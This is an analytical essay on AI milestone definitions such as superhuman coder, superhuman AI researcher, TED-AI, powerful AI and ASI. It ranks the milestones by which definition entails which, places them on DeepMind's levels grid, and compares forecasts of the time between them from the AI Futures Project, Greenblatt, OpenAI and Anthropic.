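AI companies use "superintelligence" mainly for an ambition beyond AGI, and seldom define a test for it. BGR's *What Is AI Superintelligence?* names Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the executives aiming for it. Altman wrote in 2024 that it might be "a few thousand days" away (Salim, 2024, *What is AI superintelligence?*), or about five and a half to eleven years if "a few" means two to four. Salim also reports that Altman's co-founder Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to start a company devoted to safe superintelligence and raised a billion dollars for it.

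Other people sometimes add the word "superintelligence" to a company's forecast. Lockwood, who keeps notes on such predictions, lists Amodei as expecting superintelligence "as early as 2026" and cites *Machines of Loving Grace*. In that essay, Amodei forecast powerful AI, which may or may not count as superintelligence, depending on the definition.

The limits OpenAI wants on superintelligence divide it into a safe range of ability and an unsafe one. The Future of Life Institute's statement would prohibit both ranges until its two conditions are met. OpenAI could therefore support strict limits on superintelligence and still be building what the campaigners want to ban.

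## Ranking the milestones against one another

Milestone A entails milestone B if any system that meets A's definition must also meet B's. A is then at least as demanding as B, and B can't arrive later than A, whatever anyone forecasts. Two milestones are unordered if a system could meet either one without meeting the other.

This test puts most of the milestones in a rough order, with coding at the bottom, AI research above it and general ability at the top. Several familiar pairs can't be ranked this way, often because only one of the two definitions sets conditions on speed and number.

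### The definitions side by side

| Milestone | Tasks | Compared with | Autonomy and length | Speed, number and cost | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | Well-defined research tasks | Nobody | Human direction; some tasks of a few days | Not stated | Ability |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Larger research projects | Not stated | Human supervision; length not stated | Not stated | Ability |
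| Automated Coder (AC) | All coding at an AI company | The company's coding staff | No human coders | Staff's output on 5% of the company's computing power | Ability |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Coding in AI research | The company's best coder | Autonomous at coding only | 30 times the speed and number, on 5% | Ability |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 2025 | All of AI research | The best researcher | No human researchers | Same as SC | Ability |
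| SAR, later version | All of AI R&D | Top researcher for taste, existing staff for coding | No human researchers | 1% for taste, 5% for coding | Ability |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), later version | All of AI R&D | Far above the top researcher for taste, existing staff for coding | No human researchers | Same as later SAR | Ability |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | Whole remote jobs | Any 10% of those jobs on half of US AI computing power | Ability |
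| Powerful AI | Most fields, and everything a remote worker does | Nobel Prize winners; the most capable humans | Tasks of hours to weeks | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Ability |
| ASI (AI Futures Project, later version) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Far above the best humans | Whole remote jobs | Not stated | Ability |
| Charter AGI | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | "Highly autonomous" | Not stated | Disputed |

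A milestone is easier to meet when its definition leaves out a requirement. OpenAI's two research milestones don't specify how skilled the AI has to be, so other milestones easily entail them, but an AI that meets them need not meet many others.

### Coding and AI research

The automated research intern entails none of the other milestones. A system could qualify by finishing one in five three-day tasks with a person steering it, and such a system couldn't replace a coding staff or choose its own experiments. Nearly every other milestone in the table entails the intern, though for AC and SC this depends on counting a days-long coding job as a research task. OpenAI seems to count it that way, since its evidence for the intern came from coding agents.

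SC entails AC by a wide margin. In the earlier example of a company with 500 researchers, SC requires the labour of 450,000 top coders and AC only that of the existing 500. The weakest premise is that a high average speed is enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland require an SC's agents to be 30 times as fast as the top coder on average, which might allow them to fail completely at a few tasks. If a company still needed people for 1% of its coding, it couldn't do without its coding staff, and its SC would not be an AC. The definitions also assume different amounts of computing power, since SC refers to what the company has when the system arrives and AC to the present-day supply. But the SC's margin is 900-fold, so computing power would have to grow by about that much before this difference could make the entailment fail.

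Under the 2025 definition, an SAR is also an SC because coding is part of AI research, so Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude that SC can't come after SAR. This assumes that an AI matching the best researchers also codes as well as the best coder. But some excellent researchers are ordinary programmers who leave the hard engineering to colleagues. The definition mostly solves this problem by requiring an SAR to match other top researchers with complementary skills, but it solves it completely only if the company's best coder counts as one of those researchers.

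An AI can meet the later definition of SAR without being an SC. It has to be an AC, but an AC only needs to produce as much code as the existing staff. A company's AI could therefore make all its researchers obsolete while supplying far less coding labour than SC requires. An SC without research taste isn't an SAR, so neither milestone implies the other. However, any AI that meets the 2025 definition of SAR also meets the later one. The later definition allows 1% of the company's computing power for research taste. On that budget, the 2025 SAR would supply the equivalent of 90,000 top researchers, and 500 would be enough.

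The later SIAR entails the later SAR, since it has far better research taste and must also be an AC. It does not entail SC or the 2025 SAR, because an AI could choose experiments better than any human who has ever lived and still write code only as fast as the present staff.

An AI that meets either version of SAR would probably also qualify as OpenAI's automated AI researcher, because an AI that can do the whole job alone should also be able to do large projects under supervision. It might still fall short on alignment, which OpenAI wants its system to advance along with deep learning, because an AI could be very good at making models more capable but poor at making them behave as intended.

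The reverse may well not hold, because people would supervise OpenAI's 2028 system. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that people still chose what its research should focus on, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. A company with an SAR could leave deployment decisions to people, since those are partly about policy, but setting priorities and judging results take research taste. If the 2028 system still needs people for that, OpenAI can't dispense with its researchers and the system isn't an SAR. It might be an SAR if it could manage alone and OpenAI chose to supervise it anyway.

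### General ability

TED-AI seems to entail the later SAR, because a TED-AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and AI research is one. The weak premise is that AI research isn't among the 5% of remote jobs the test leaves out. The definition allows for a system that can do nearly everything except AI research, though such a system would be odd, since it would probably have to match top programmers and mathematicians.

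Computing power is a less obvious problem. Suppose that the United States has 20 million remote jobs and that one company owns a fifth of the country's AI computing power. A TED-AI has to be able to do 1.9 million jobs on half of the country's supply, so 1% of the company's supply might be enough for only 7,600 jobs. That is about 15 times the 500 researchers whose judgment an SAR has to replace. If AI research took more than 15 times as much computing power as the average remote job, a system could be a TED-AI and still need too much computing power to be an SAR. This seems quite possible, because the average includes a lot of routine office work.

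TED-AI and powerful AI require nearly the same quality, about that of the best people at almost any remote work. They differ more in quantity. A TED-AI can work at human speed, and in this example the company's chips might run only 760,000 copies, while powerful AI requires millions of copies working at 10 times human speed or more. An AI can therefore be a TED-AI without being powerful AI. The reverse may also be possible, because Amodei only requires powerful AI to do tasks that take up to weeks, while a TED-AI has to take over whole jobs.

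Powerful AI probably entails the later SAR, on the reading proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. His sketch of a timeline on which Anthropic's forecast could come true put the automation of AI R&D just before powerful AI, with performance in other fields lagging behind. The link is weakest for research programmes that last longer than a few weeks.

ASI ranks above both TED-AI and powerful AI in quality, but its definition doesn't set a minimum speed or a limit on the computing power used for each job. Under a literal reading, an AI so large that a technology company's entire supply of chips could run only one copy might be an ASI without being either of the others. Hardly anyone would expect a superintelligence to always need that many chips, since it could work on its own efficiency, but that prediction isn't part of the definition.

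ASI also entails SIAR, again unless AI research is an exception, even though the two definitions use different comparison groups. Suppose a company hires only the best one in 1,000 of the people who could train as AI researchers, and its top researcher is one in 1,000 among those hires. An SIAR is then 9.3 standard deviations above the company's median. A researcher at that level would be about 10 standard deviations above the median of everyone who could train. If the best human is one in a million in that larger group, or about 4.8 standard deviations above its median, an ASI has to be at about 14, which is higher than the SIAR.

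The definitions of SIAR and TED-AI don't rank one above the other. An SIAR may be unable to draft a contract, and a TED-AI doesn't have to be better at AI research than the best human. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect one before the other, but those reasons would have to come from evidence about how AI develops.

Some definitions of superintelligence rank much lower than the name suggests. A TED-AI would match human cognitive performance in a broad range of tasks, which is enough to count as superintelligent under the Sanders and Casar proposal. Their ban would therefore cover the systems at which the AI Futures Project's Plan A pauses. The definition in ControlAI's bill doesn't fit into the ranking, because a narrow hacking system could meet it and almost none of the others.

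The rank of the charter's AGI depends on how its definition is read. The weak reading requires AI to outperform the average worker at over half of paid non-physical work. TED-AI, powerful AI and ASI all entail this, but it entails no other milestone in the table, because "most" work can leave out AI research and coding. The strong reading is in some respects the hardest milestone here, but it neither entails nor is entailed by any other. It requires physical work, which even an ASI need not be able to do, and it could also leave out AI research. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to require robots, since the company shut down its robotics division in 2021. Without that requirement, ASI would come close to entailing the strong reading.

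### Where the milestones fall on DeepMind's grid

| Milestone | Approximate place on the grid |
|---|---|
| Automated research intern | None, because the definition doesn't compare it with anyone |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | None, for the same reason |
| AC | Perhaps Expert Narrow, if the company's coders are around the 90th percentile of their profession |
| SC and both versions of SAR | Exceptional Narrow |
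| SIAR | Superhuman Narrow |
| TED-AI | Exceptional AGI |
| Powerful AI | Exceptional AGI or ASI, depending on the clause |
| ASI (AI Futures Project) | ASI, with a margin the grid doesn't require |
| Charter AGI | Exceptional AGI according to DeepMind's researchers; Competent or lower on the weak reading |

TED-AI falls just short of Level 5, the top level, because it only has to equal the best experts, whereas Level 5 requires an AI to beat everyone. AC is hard to place because it is defined by output, while the grid rates skill. A very large number of mediocre agents might get as much done as a small elite staff.

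The AI-research milestones fit the grid awkwardly. AI research includes mathematics, programming, statistics, planning and writing, so "narrow" doesn't describe it well, but it covers far fewer tasks than "general" implies. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticize DeepMind's researchers for treating generality as a choice between two values. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, defines levels of generality for AI agents instead. On a graded scale, an SAR could rank above a chess program for breadth but well below a TED-AI.

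### Comparing copies and speed

The amounts of labour the definitions require are easier to compare at a single company. Suppose again that the company has 500 researchers, who all write code, and owns a fifth of American AI computing power. Suppose also that it used all its chips to train its best model, and that powerful AI runs as a million copies at 10 times human speed, near the bottom of Amodei's range.

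| Milestone | What the definition requires | Labour if the company used all its computing power |
|---|---|---|
| AC | The work of 500 coders on 5% | 10,000 coders |
| SC | 15,000 agents × 30 = 450,000 top coders on 5% | 9 million top coders |
| Later SAR | The research taste of 500 top researchers on 1% | 50,000 top researchers |
| TED-AI | 1.9 million remote jobs on half of the US supply | 760,000 workers |
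| Powerful AI | 1 million copies × 10 = 10 million workers on the training chips | 10 million workers |

These figures are based on the assumptions that work divides perfectly among copies and that labour grows in proportion to computing power. They also exclude the extra hours that software can work.

SC and powerful AI come out almost equal, supplying the labour of 9 million and 10 million people respectively. So although SC covers only coding, it requires about as much labour from each chip as powerful AI does, and far more than TED-AI. The similarity is partly an accident of the company's size, because the SC figure depends on the number of staff. With 2,000 researchers, it would rise to 36 million, while the figure for powerful AI would stay the same. The figure for powerful AI would rise to 100 million if it ran at 100 times human speed.

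Multiplying copies by speed also understates the value of speed. In the AI Futures Project's model, the benefit of extra coders grows roughly with the square root of their number, so 100 times as many coders are worth about as much as the original staff working 10 times as fast. If the company used all its computing power, it would run 300,000 SC agents, or 600 times its human staff. The square root of 600 is about 24.5, and each agent works at 30 times human speed, so coding would go about 730 times as fast. A million copies of powerful AI, or 2,000 times the staff, each working at 10 times human speed, would make coding about 450 times as fast. The SC would therefore speed up coding more, even though it supplies slightly less total labour.

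The square root is a rough approximation and might not hold for a million agents on one project, but it shows why a definition should state speed and number separately. By the same rule, ten million people working at human speed would make coding only about 140 times as fast.

### Three imagined systems

Imagined systems with extreme strengths and weaknesses can show whether the ranking holds up:

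- A perfect coder meets every condition for SC, and no human can program better, but it has no research taste.
- An average worker does every kind of non-physical work as well as the median person in that job, at human speed, and runs in a billion copies.
- A brilliant scientist beats every human at any scientific task that would take a person up to a week, including AI research, but loses track of anything longer.

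| Milestone | Perfect coder | Average worker, a billion copies | Brilliant scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | On a weak reading | On a weak reading | On a weak reading |
| AC | Yes | Unclear | No |
| SC | Yes | No | No |
| SAR (both versions), SIAR and ASI | No | No | No |
| TED-AI | No | Passes the test but not the definition | No |
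| Powerful AI | No | No | No |
| Charter AGI, weak reading | No | Yes, if being cheaper counts as outperforming | No |

None of these systems meets one milestone while clearly failing another that the first entails, so the ranking holds. The perfect coder also shows that a milestone for one skill implies little about other skills, because it could keep getting better at programming forever without coming any closer to SAR.

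The average worker could pass TED-AI's test without meeting its definition, because it could automate 95% of remote jobs without equalling a top expert at anything. Whether it would be an AC depends on how well running many copies can make up for limited skill. A million average programmers could probably outproduce an AI company's staff on routine code, but there may be problems that none of them can solve. The average worker would be a Competent AGI on DeepMind's grid. It could also change the economy far more than the perfect coder would, so a system's place in the ranking is a poor guide to its effects.

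The scientist meets only the easiest milestone with certainty, although it might make more discoveries than the other two combined. A human supervisor could divide a year's research into week-long pieces and carry the results from one to the next, so the scientist might qualify as OpenAI's automated AI researcher. It couldn't be an SAR, because an SAR must work without such a supervisor.

The scientist by itself isn't an SAR, although it might well form one when combined with working software, such as a program that stores its notes and retrieves them when necessary. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". It argues that retrieving records hides the lack of a memory that updates with experience, and that such workarounds don't scale to tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd makes a simpler argument against the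 view that AI already has the raw intelligence for AGI and needs only the right software. He says that building the software is a large part of the challenge, and that the AGI doesn't exist until somebody has done it. The same reasoning applies to the scientist.

### The objection from uneven abilities

The three systems exaggerate a real problem. AI abilities are so uneven that placing a system on a single scale can be misleading. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues that this has made the term AGI nearly useless. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the common definitions of AGI at about the same time. Because its abilities are uneven, it could meet some definitions long before others.

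Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud, which is clear enough to point at from far away. In the early 2000s, the term usefully distinguished general systems from programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. By 2026, she argues, AI was inside the cloud, past some people's definitions of AGI and well short of others'. Serious people had announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. She thinks superintelligence is just as fuzzy a concept, but still distant enough for the term to be useful.

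In an earlier talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gave reasons to expect the unevenness to last. Some tasks, such as coding, provide quick feedback for training, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy was right. An AI can read a codebase as text, but much office work depends on knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to call. In some settings, people try to make the AI fail. Physical work is another source of unevenness, and it can matter even in jobs that look purely cognitive, such as event planning, where it helps to walk around the venue.

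Toner's explanation is a reason to treat SIAR and TED-AI as separate milestones. She thinks an AI that can automate AI R&D might quickly fix its remaining weaknesses, as many people expect, but she doesn't want anyone to assume it will. One of her colleagues manages grants through several awkward university systems, and she suspects that an AI built to do that job would have to be adapted again for the next institution. An SIAR could be excellent at designing training methods and still face that problem thousands of times.

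Unevenness also makes overall scores hard to interpret. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains that putting a law test and a mathematics test on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make a gain of 0.05 mean the same thing in both. Even if it did, someone would still have to decide whether a gain in one can make up for a failure in the other. An AI that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50, but its geometric mean, which penalises imbalance, is 30, and its weakest ability might limit it to 10. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes calculating the score under a range of such rules, from lenient to strict, and reporting the whole curve.

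The order in which an AI acquires skills can also matter for safety. Morris and colleagues warned that an AI could be dangerous if it acquired strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A single score would not show which came first.

These are good arguments against describing a system with one number, but entailment doesn't need one. One definition entails another if it requires at least as much on every condition, so there is no need to weigh law against mathematics. The cognitive profiles proposed by Burnell and colleagues can be compared the same way. A profile at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties ranks above a profile at the median on all ten, however the faculties are weighted. If each profile is higher on some faculties, they can't be ranked without weights, and it's better to leave them unordered.

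This partial order still settles many comparisons. Leaving aside OpenAI's three milestones, which are too loosely worded, the other eight in the table make 28 pairs:

- The wording alone settles 7 pairs, such as SC and AC, although a few of these have the minor weak premises already described.
- Another 8 follow if the broader systems can do AI research, manage long projects and run cheaply enough. These include TED-AI and the later SAR.
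- A further 7 follow if one ignores speed, number and cost and compares only the quality of the work. These include ASI and powerful AI.

That leaves six pairs unranked. TED-AI and powerful AI are too close to order, and SC and the later SAR test different things. The other four pairs are SIAR with each of SC, the 2025 SAR, TED-AI and powerful AI.

Toner's own advice is compatible with this approach. She recommends that anyone predicting a sudden change in the world name the specific milestone that would trigger it and explain why. Her first example, fully automated AI R&D, is essentially the later SAR. Another is self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips. None of the milestones in the table entails self-sufficiency, because even an ASI might have no way to run a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. They argue in AI Snake Oil that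 AGI marks no discontinuity, so nobody could act on a company's announcement of it. Ranking the definitions can't settle that disagreement, which is about AI's effects on the world.

The links between milestones are weakest where they depend on vague qualifiers. Toner quotes a complaint by Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that people can interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in massively different ways. Whether TED-AI entails SAR depends on those words. The AI Futures Project could remove much of the doubt by adding that AI research cannot be one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

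## How far apart the milestones are

A ranking shows which of two milestones is harder, but not how much harder. The harder one could come within a week of the easier one or decades later. AI has not yet crossed most of these gaps, so estimates of their size are forecasts. The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project and Greenblatt.

### How long people would need

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI. They assumed a fixed staff and supply of chips, so all progress would have to come from better software. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone. A speed-up of 5 means a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it.

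| Step | Human-only time (median) | 80% range | Speed-up, from start to end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years, if not zero | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The four-year estimate for getting from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) combines several guesses about what the coder would lack. If it only needed new training exercises that took no more computing power to run than the old ones, people might take two years to build them. If the exercises needed much more computing power, or if research taste required a scientific breakthrough, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed about five years.

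The 19 years come from a formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would have spent 10 years of research on reaching an AI as good as the median researcher at a leading company, and would need another 5 to reach SAR. Total effort would then have grown by a factor of 1.5. An SIAR is twice as far above an SAR as an SAR is above the median researcher, so effort has to grow by that factor twice more:

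15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

The result is very sensitive to the 5. If people needed 10 years to get from the median researcher to SAR, the same formula would give 60 years for the next step. This is partly why the range runs from about two years to nearly four centuries. For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a further advance about 1.5 times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. They thought the upper limit of a million years was probably too high, though progress from software alone might conceivably slow that much.

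### Where the speed-ups come from

A superhuman coder would make coding perhaps 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore looked for ways such fast coding could get more out of the same chips. A company could give its most urgent project all the chips for a while, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they ruined a run. They estimated the combined gain at a factor of about 5.8, then lowered it to 5.

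For SAR, a similar list of gains gave Kokotajlo and Lifland a speed-up of 417, which they thought was too high. Two other methods, both based partly on surveys, gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. One of these methods starts with a staff that works 30 times faster but has no extra chips, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. Extrapolating from informal polls, they guessed that this shortage of computing power would cut the rate of progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, so the staff would advance about 7 times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. They then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

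The speed-ups for SIAR and ASI are more speculative. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person there. The median answer for research taste alone was 3.25 times faster than with a median staff. An SIAR is two of these median-to-best steps above an SAR, which multiplies the SAR's speed-up by about 10, to 250. They guessed that ASI would multiply it by another 8.

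Eight answers about human researchers are weak evidence for how much a system far more capable than any human would achieve. In December 2025, a disclaimer was added that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### How 118 years become one

The three human-only medians add up to 118 years. To turn them into calendar time, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the speed-up rises exponentially during each step. A simple formula for this is:

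calendar time = human-only time × (1/start − 1/end) / ln(end/start)

From SC to SAR, the speed-up starts at 5 and ends at 25:

4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.40 years

By this formula, the step from SC to SAR takes just under five months. The first year's worth of human research takes about two months, and the fourth takes 18 days because the AI has improved by then. Including the 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR lowers the median to about 0.34 years, close to the published 0.3. The formula also reproduces the published medians for the other two steps. The step from SIAR to ASI takes the least calendar time, although it would take people the longest.

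The three published medians add up to about nine months, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for ASI was April 2028, 13 months after the March 2027 date they assumed for SC. These figures are consistent because medians don't add up when delays have a small chance of being very long. Suppose milestone A is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years, and milestone B then takes another 1, 2 or 6 years with the same odds. The median wait for A and the median gap between A and B are both 2 years, but the median wait for B is 7 years, because a long delay at either stage makes the total long. Subtracting one median date from another can therefore greatly overstate the typical gap.

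The short calendar times depend on the speed-ups. If they were 5, 10, 25 and 50 rather than 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, the formula would give about 4.6 years for the three steps instead of less than one. The AI Futures Project also consulted professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who expected somewhat longer gaps, with medians of 0.55 years from SC to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR.

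### The revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has a slower median path from superhuman coder to superintelligence than *AI 2027*, mainly because it estimates that AI's research taste improves more slowly. It still gives a 38% chance that the path will be as fast as the *AI 2027* median. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste is improving.

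If the first doubling took six months, four doublings would take 15 months at the old ratio and 32 months at the new one. At the old ratio, any number of doublings would fit within 20 months, although real progress would eventually reach some limit. The new model also includes growth in the supply of chips, so AI can keep improving even when better taste alone can't sustain the pace.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of ASI arriving within a year of AC and a 43% chance of it arriving within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy. His median date for AC was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of it arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2085.

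These dates changed a lot during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's first quarterly update, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland put it in mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Lifland's around mid-2033. By August, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of *AI 2027*. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered 60%, which would put it in early 2028. He noted that this roughly agreed with the group's three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue.

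Reaching the first milestone sooner doesn't necessarily shorten the time between milestones. In August the group changed its forecasting model to include the time needed to train a new AI, because a better algorithm is of little use until a company has trained an AI with it. This made very short gaps less likely. To allow for delays that nobody had thought of, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations.

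Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree about what happens after AC. According to the AI Futures Project, the biggest reason is that they expect research taste to improve at different rates. In August, Kokotajlo estimated this rate at 3 on the model's scale, and Lifland estimated it at 2.3.

### Greenblatt's gaps

In November 2025, Greenblatt worked out for Redwood Research what would have to happen for Anthropic's forecast to come true:

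- September 2026: AI makes research engineers about five times as productive.
- December 2026: AI can do essentially all research engineering.
- February 2027: AI can do essentially all AI R&D, though it still lags in other fields.
- March 2027: a company finishes training powerful AI.

The last three steps take only about three months. This isn't independent evidence that the gaps are short, because Greenblatt mostly took the sequence from *AI 2027* and compressed it to fit Anthropic's date. *AI 2027* has six months between the superhuman coder and the point where he estimates powerful AI arrives, and he cut this to three and a half. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and thought the gap between automated engineering and powerful AI might be one to four years.

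The following spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. AI had become much better than he expected at large software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. He also forecast "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. People could still contribute at that point, so parity is a weaker milestone than full automation.

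Greenblatt's median for parity was early 2031, and his median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later. But his median for the gap, assuming parity arrives before 2035, was only 1.75 years. Part of the difference arises because the median gap between two dates need not equal the gap between their medians. He also expects faster progress if parity comes early, so assuming parity before 2035 shortens the gap.

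In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described his dates as close to Lifland's, but with AC somewhat sooner and TED-AI later, which implies a longer gap between the two than Lifland expected. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected full automation of AI R&D around 2030 or 2031 and AI that beats all humans on the job around 2033. But if he saw AI R&D fully automated, he would expect the second milestone to follow, probably within a year.

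### The case for long gaps

The strongest reason to expect long gaps is that research needs chips as well as researchers. A company with unlimited AI coders would still have to choose which experiments to run. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested that current AI mainly helps researchers find the discoveries that their existing chips already make possible. If people could reach the next major advance by 2029 on their own, AI might bring it forward to 2028. If they would otherwise need until 2035, AI might save them less than a year, because it can't help much with whatever is holding them back.

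Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better research taste makes each experiment worth more. Even if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed that up, AI could still more than double the pace of research by choosing much better experiments. This is a good answer to the claim that the slowest task sets a fixed limit on progress, but it only works if taste can improve far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it can, because they see no sign that the best human researchers are close to a limit.

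Data could also hold AI back. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland suspects that dropping this assumption would delay AC a little. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, thinks most current progress relies on data from human experts, which a company can't produce just by running more copies of its AI. Greenblatt replies that much of AI research is easy to practise on a small scale. An AI can train tiny models thousands of times and measure whether each one learned faster. He expects the skills to carry over fairly well to larger experiments, but this is uncertain. Many other jobs have no equivalent of a tiny model to practise on.

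Research taste may improve more slowly than coding. In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt found that AI had poor judgment in many fields and that its judgment was improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. He thought AI was at least several years away from using expensive experiments as efficiently as top researchers do. By August there was some evidence against this. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. One would expect AI to do best on such tasks, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it could set a laboratory's direction.

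Skills outside AI research could take longer still. But two Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, have argued that AI research needs such a broad range of abilities that AI might automate it after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree about the range but expect companies to automate research early, because they have the data and a strong incentive. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the long wait would come before SAR, and the gap between SAR and TED-AI could be very small because AI would already have most of the other skills by then.

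These arguments count more against reaching ASI within a year of SC than against reaching SAR in that time. People working without AI could take four years to get from SC to SAR, so even a constant fivefold speed-up would cut that to about ten months. The later steps are short only if research becomes hundreds of times faster.

### How much a definition can move a date

In the 2023 survey of AI academics, two wordings of full automation gave median forecasts of 2047 and 2116. The AI Futures Project also notes that answers changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year in which it would reach a given probability. A difference of several decades between two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect the questions they were asked more than their views about AI.

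Definitions usually matter less to forecasters who extrapolate a fast trend. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model put AC in late 2030 and the much more demanding SC about a year later. The AI Futures Project's simpler method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI was speeding up coding by a factor of 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that AC would correspond to a factor of 20. Growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. The group's other estimate for AC, a factor of 32, would add less than four months.

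But this works only for milestones on the same trend. Even a precise forecast of coding speed wouldn't show how long an AI coder would take to become a good negotiator.

### OpenAI's March 2028 and Anthropic's early 2027

Listing the main forecasts by date shows how little the order of dates reflects the order of difficulty:

| Milestone | Date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
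| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI's target |
| AC | Mid-2028; mid-2030 | Kokotajlo; Lifland, early 2026 |
| AI R&D parity | Early 2030; early 2031 | Ajeya Cotra; Greenblatt, spring 2026 |
| TED-AI | Around mid-2033 | Lifland, early 2026 |

Anthropic's powerful AI has the earliest date even though it is one of the most demanding milestones. It would almost certainly meet OpenAI's definition of an automated AI researcher, so the two companies' timelines differ by more than the year or so between their dates.

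The two forecasts can be compared properly only if both dates refer to the same milestone. In Greenblatt's version of Anthropic's forecast, AI automates AI R&D in February 2027, 13 months before OpenAI's target for a system that may be less capable. The dates for powerful AI can also be compared by counting forward from OpenAI's target. If powerful AI came only a month after the automated AI researcher, it would arrive in April 2028, 13 months later than in Greenblatt's sequence. If it took 1.75 years, his estimate for the time from parity to TED-AI, it would arrive around the end of 2029, nearly three years later than in his sequence.

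OpenAI has since kept its date but described the goal more modestly. According to *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Altman and Pachocki wrote in a June 2026 plan that AI systems might be doing a substantial part of the company's research alongside its staff by March 2028. A system could do that while people still did most of the planning. Engadget reported in September that OpenAI was still aiming for March 2028. That month Pachocki also said he hoped AI development would slow down, as Kahn reported, so a delay wouldn't necessarily mean the technology had proved harder than OpenAI expected.

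Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the view in its original statement, according to Redwood Research. In a thought experiment in January 2026, Amodei placed the country of geniuses around 2027.

How much the companies disagree depends on how confident they are, and neither has given a probability. Anthropic wrote that it "expected" powerful AI by early 2027, but also that it "could" emerge that soon. It also told the White House that powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Pachocki called OpenAI's dates internal goals and said the company might be "quite wrong about them". If Anthropic meant a one-in-four chance by early 2027, its forecast is compatible with OpenAI's target. If it meant that powerful AI was more likely than not by then, the companies have very different expectations,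 and OpenAI's target would be surprisingly late, since it is for a much less demanding system.

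## Which milestones the AI systems of late 2026 meet

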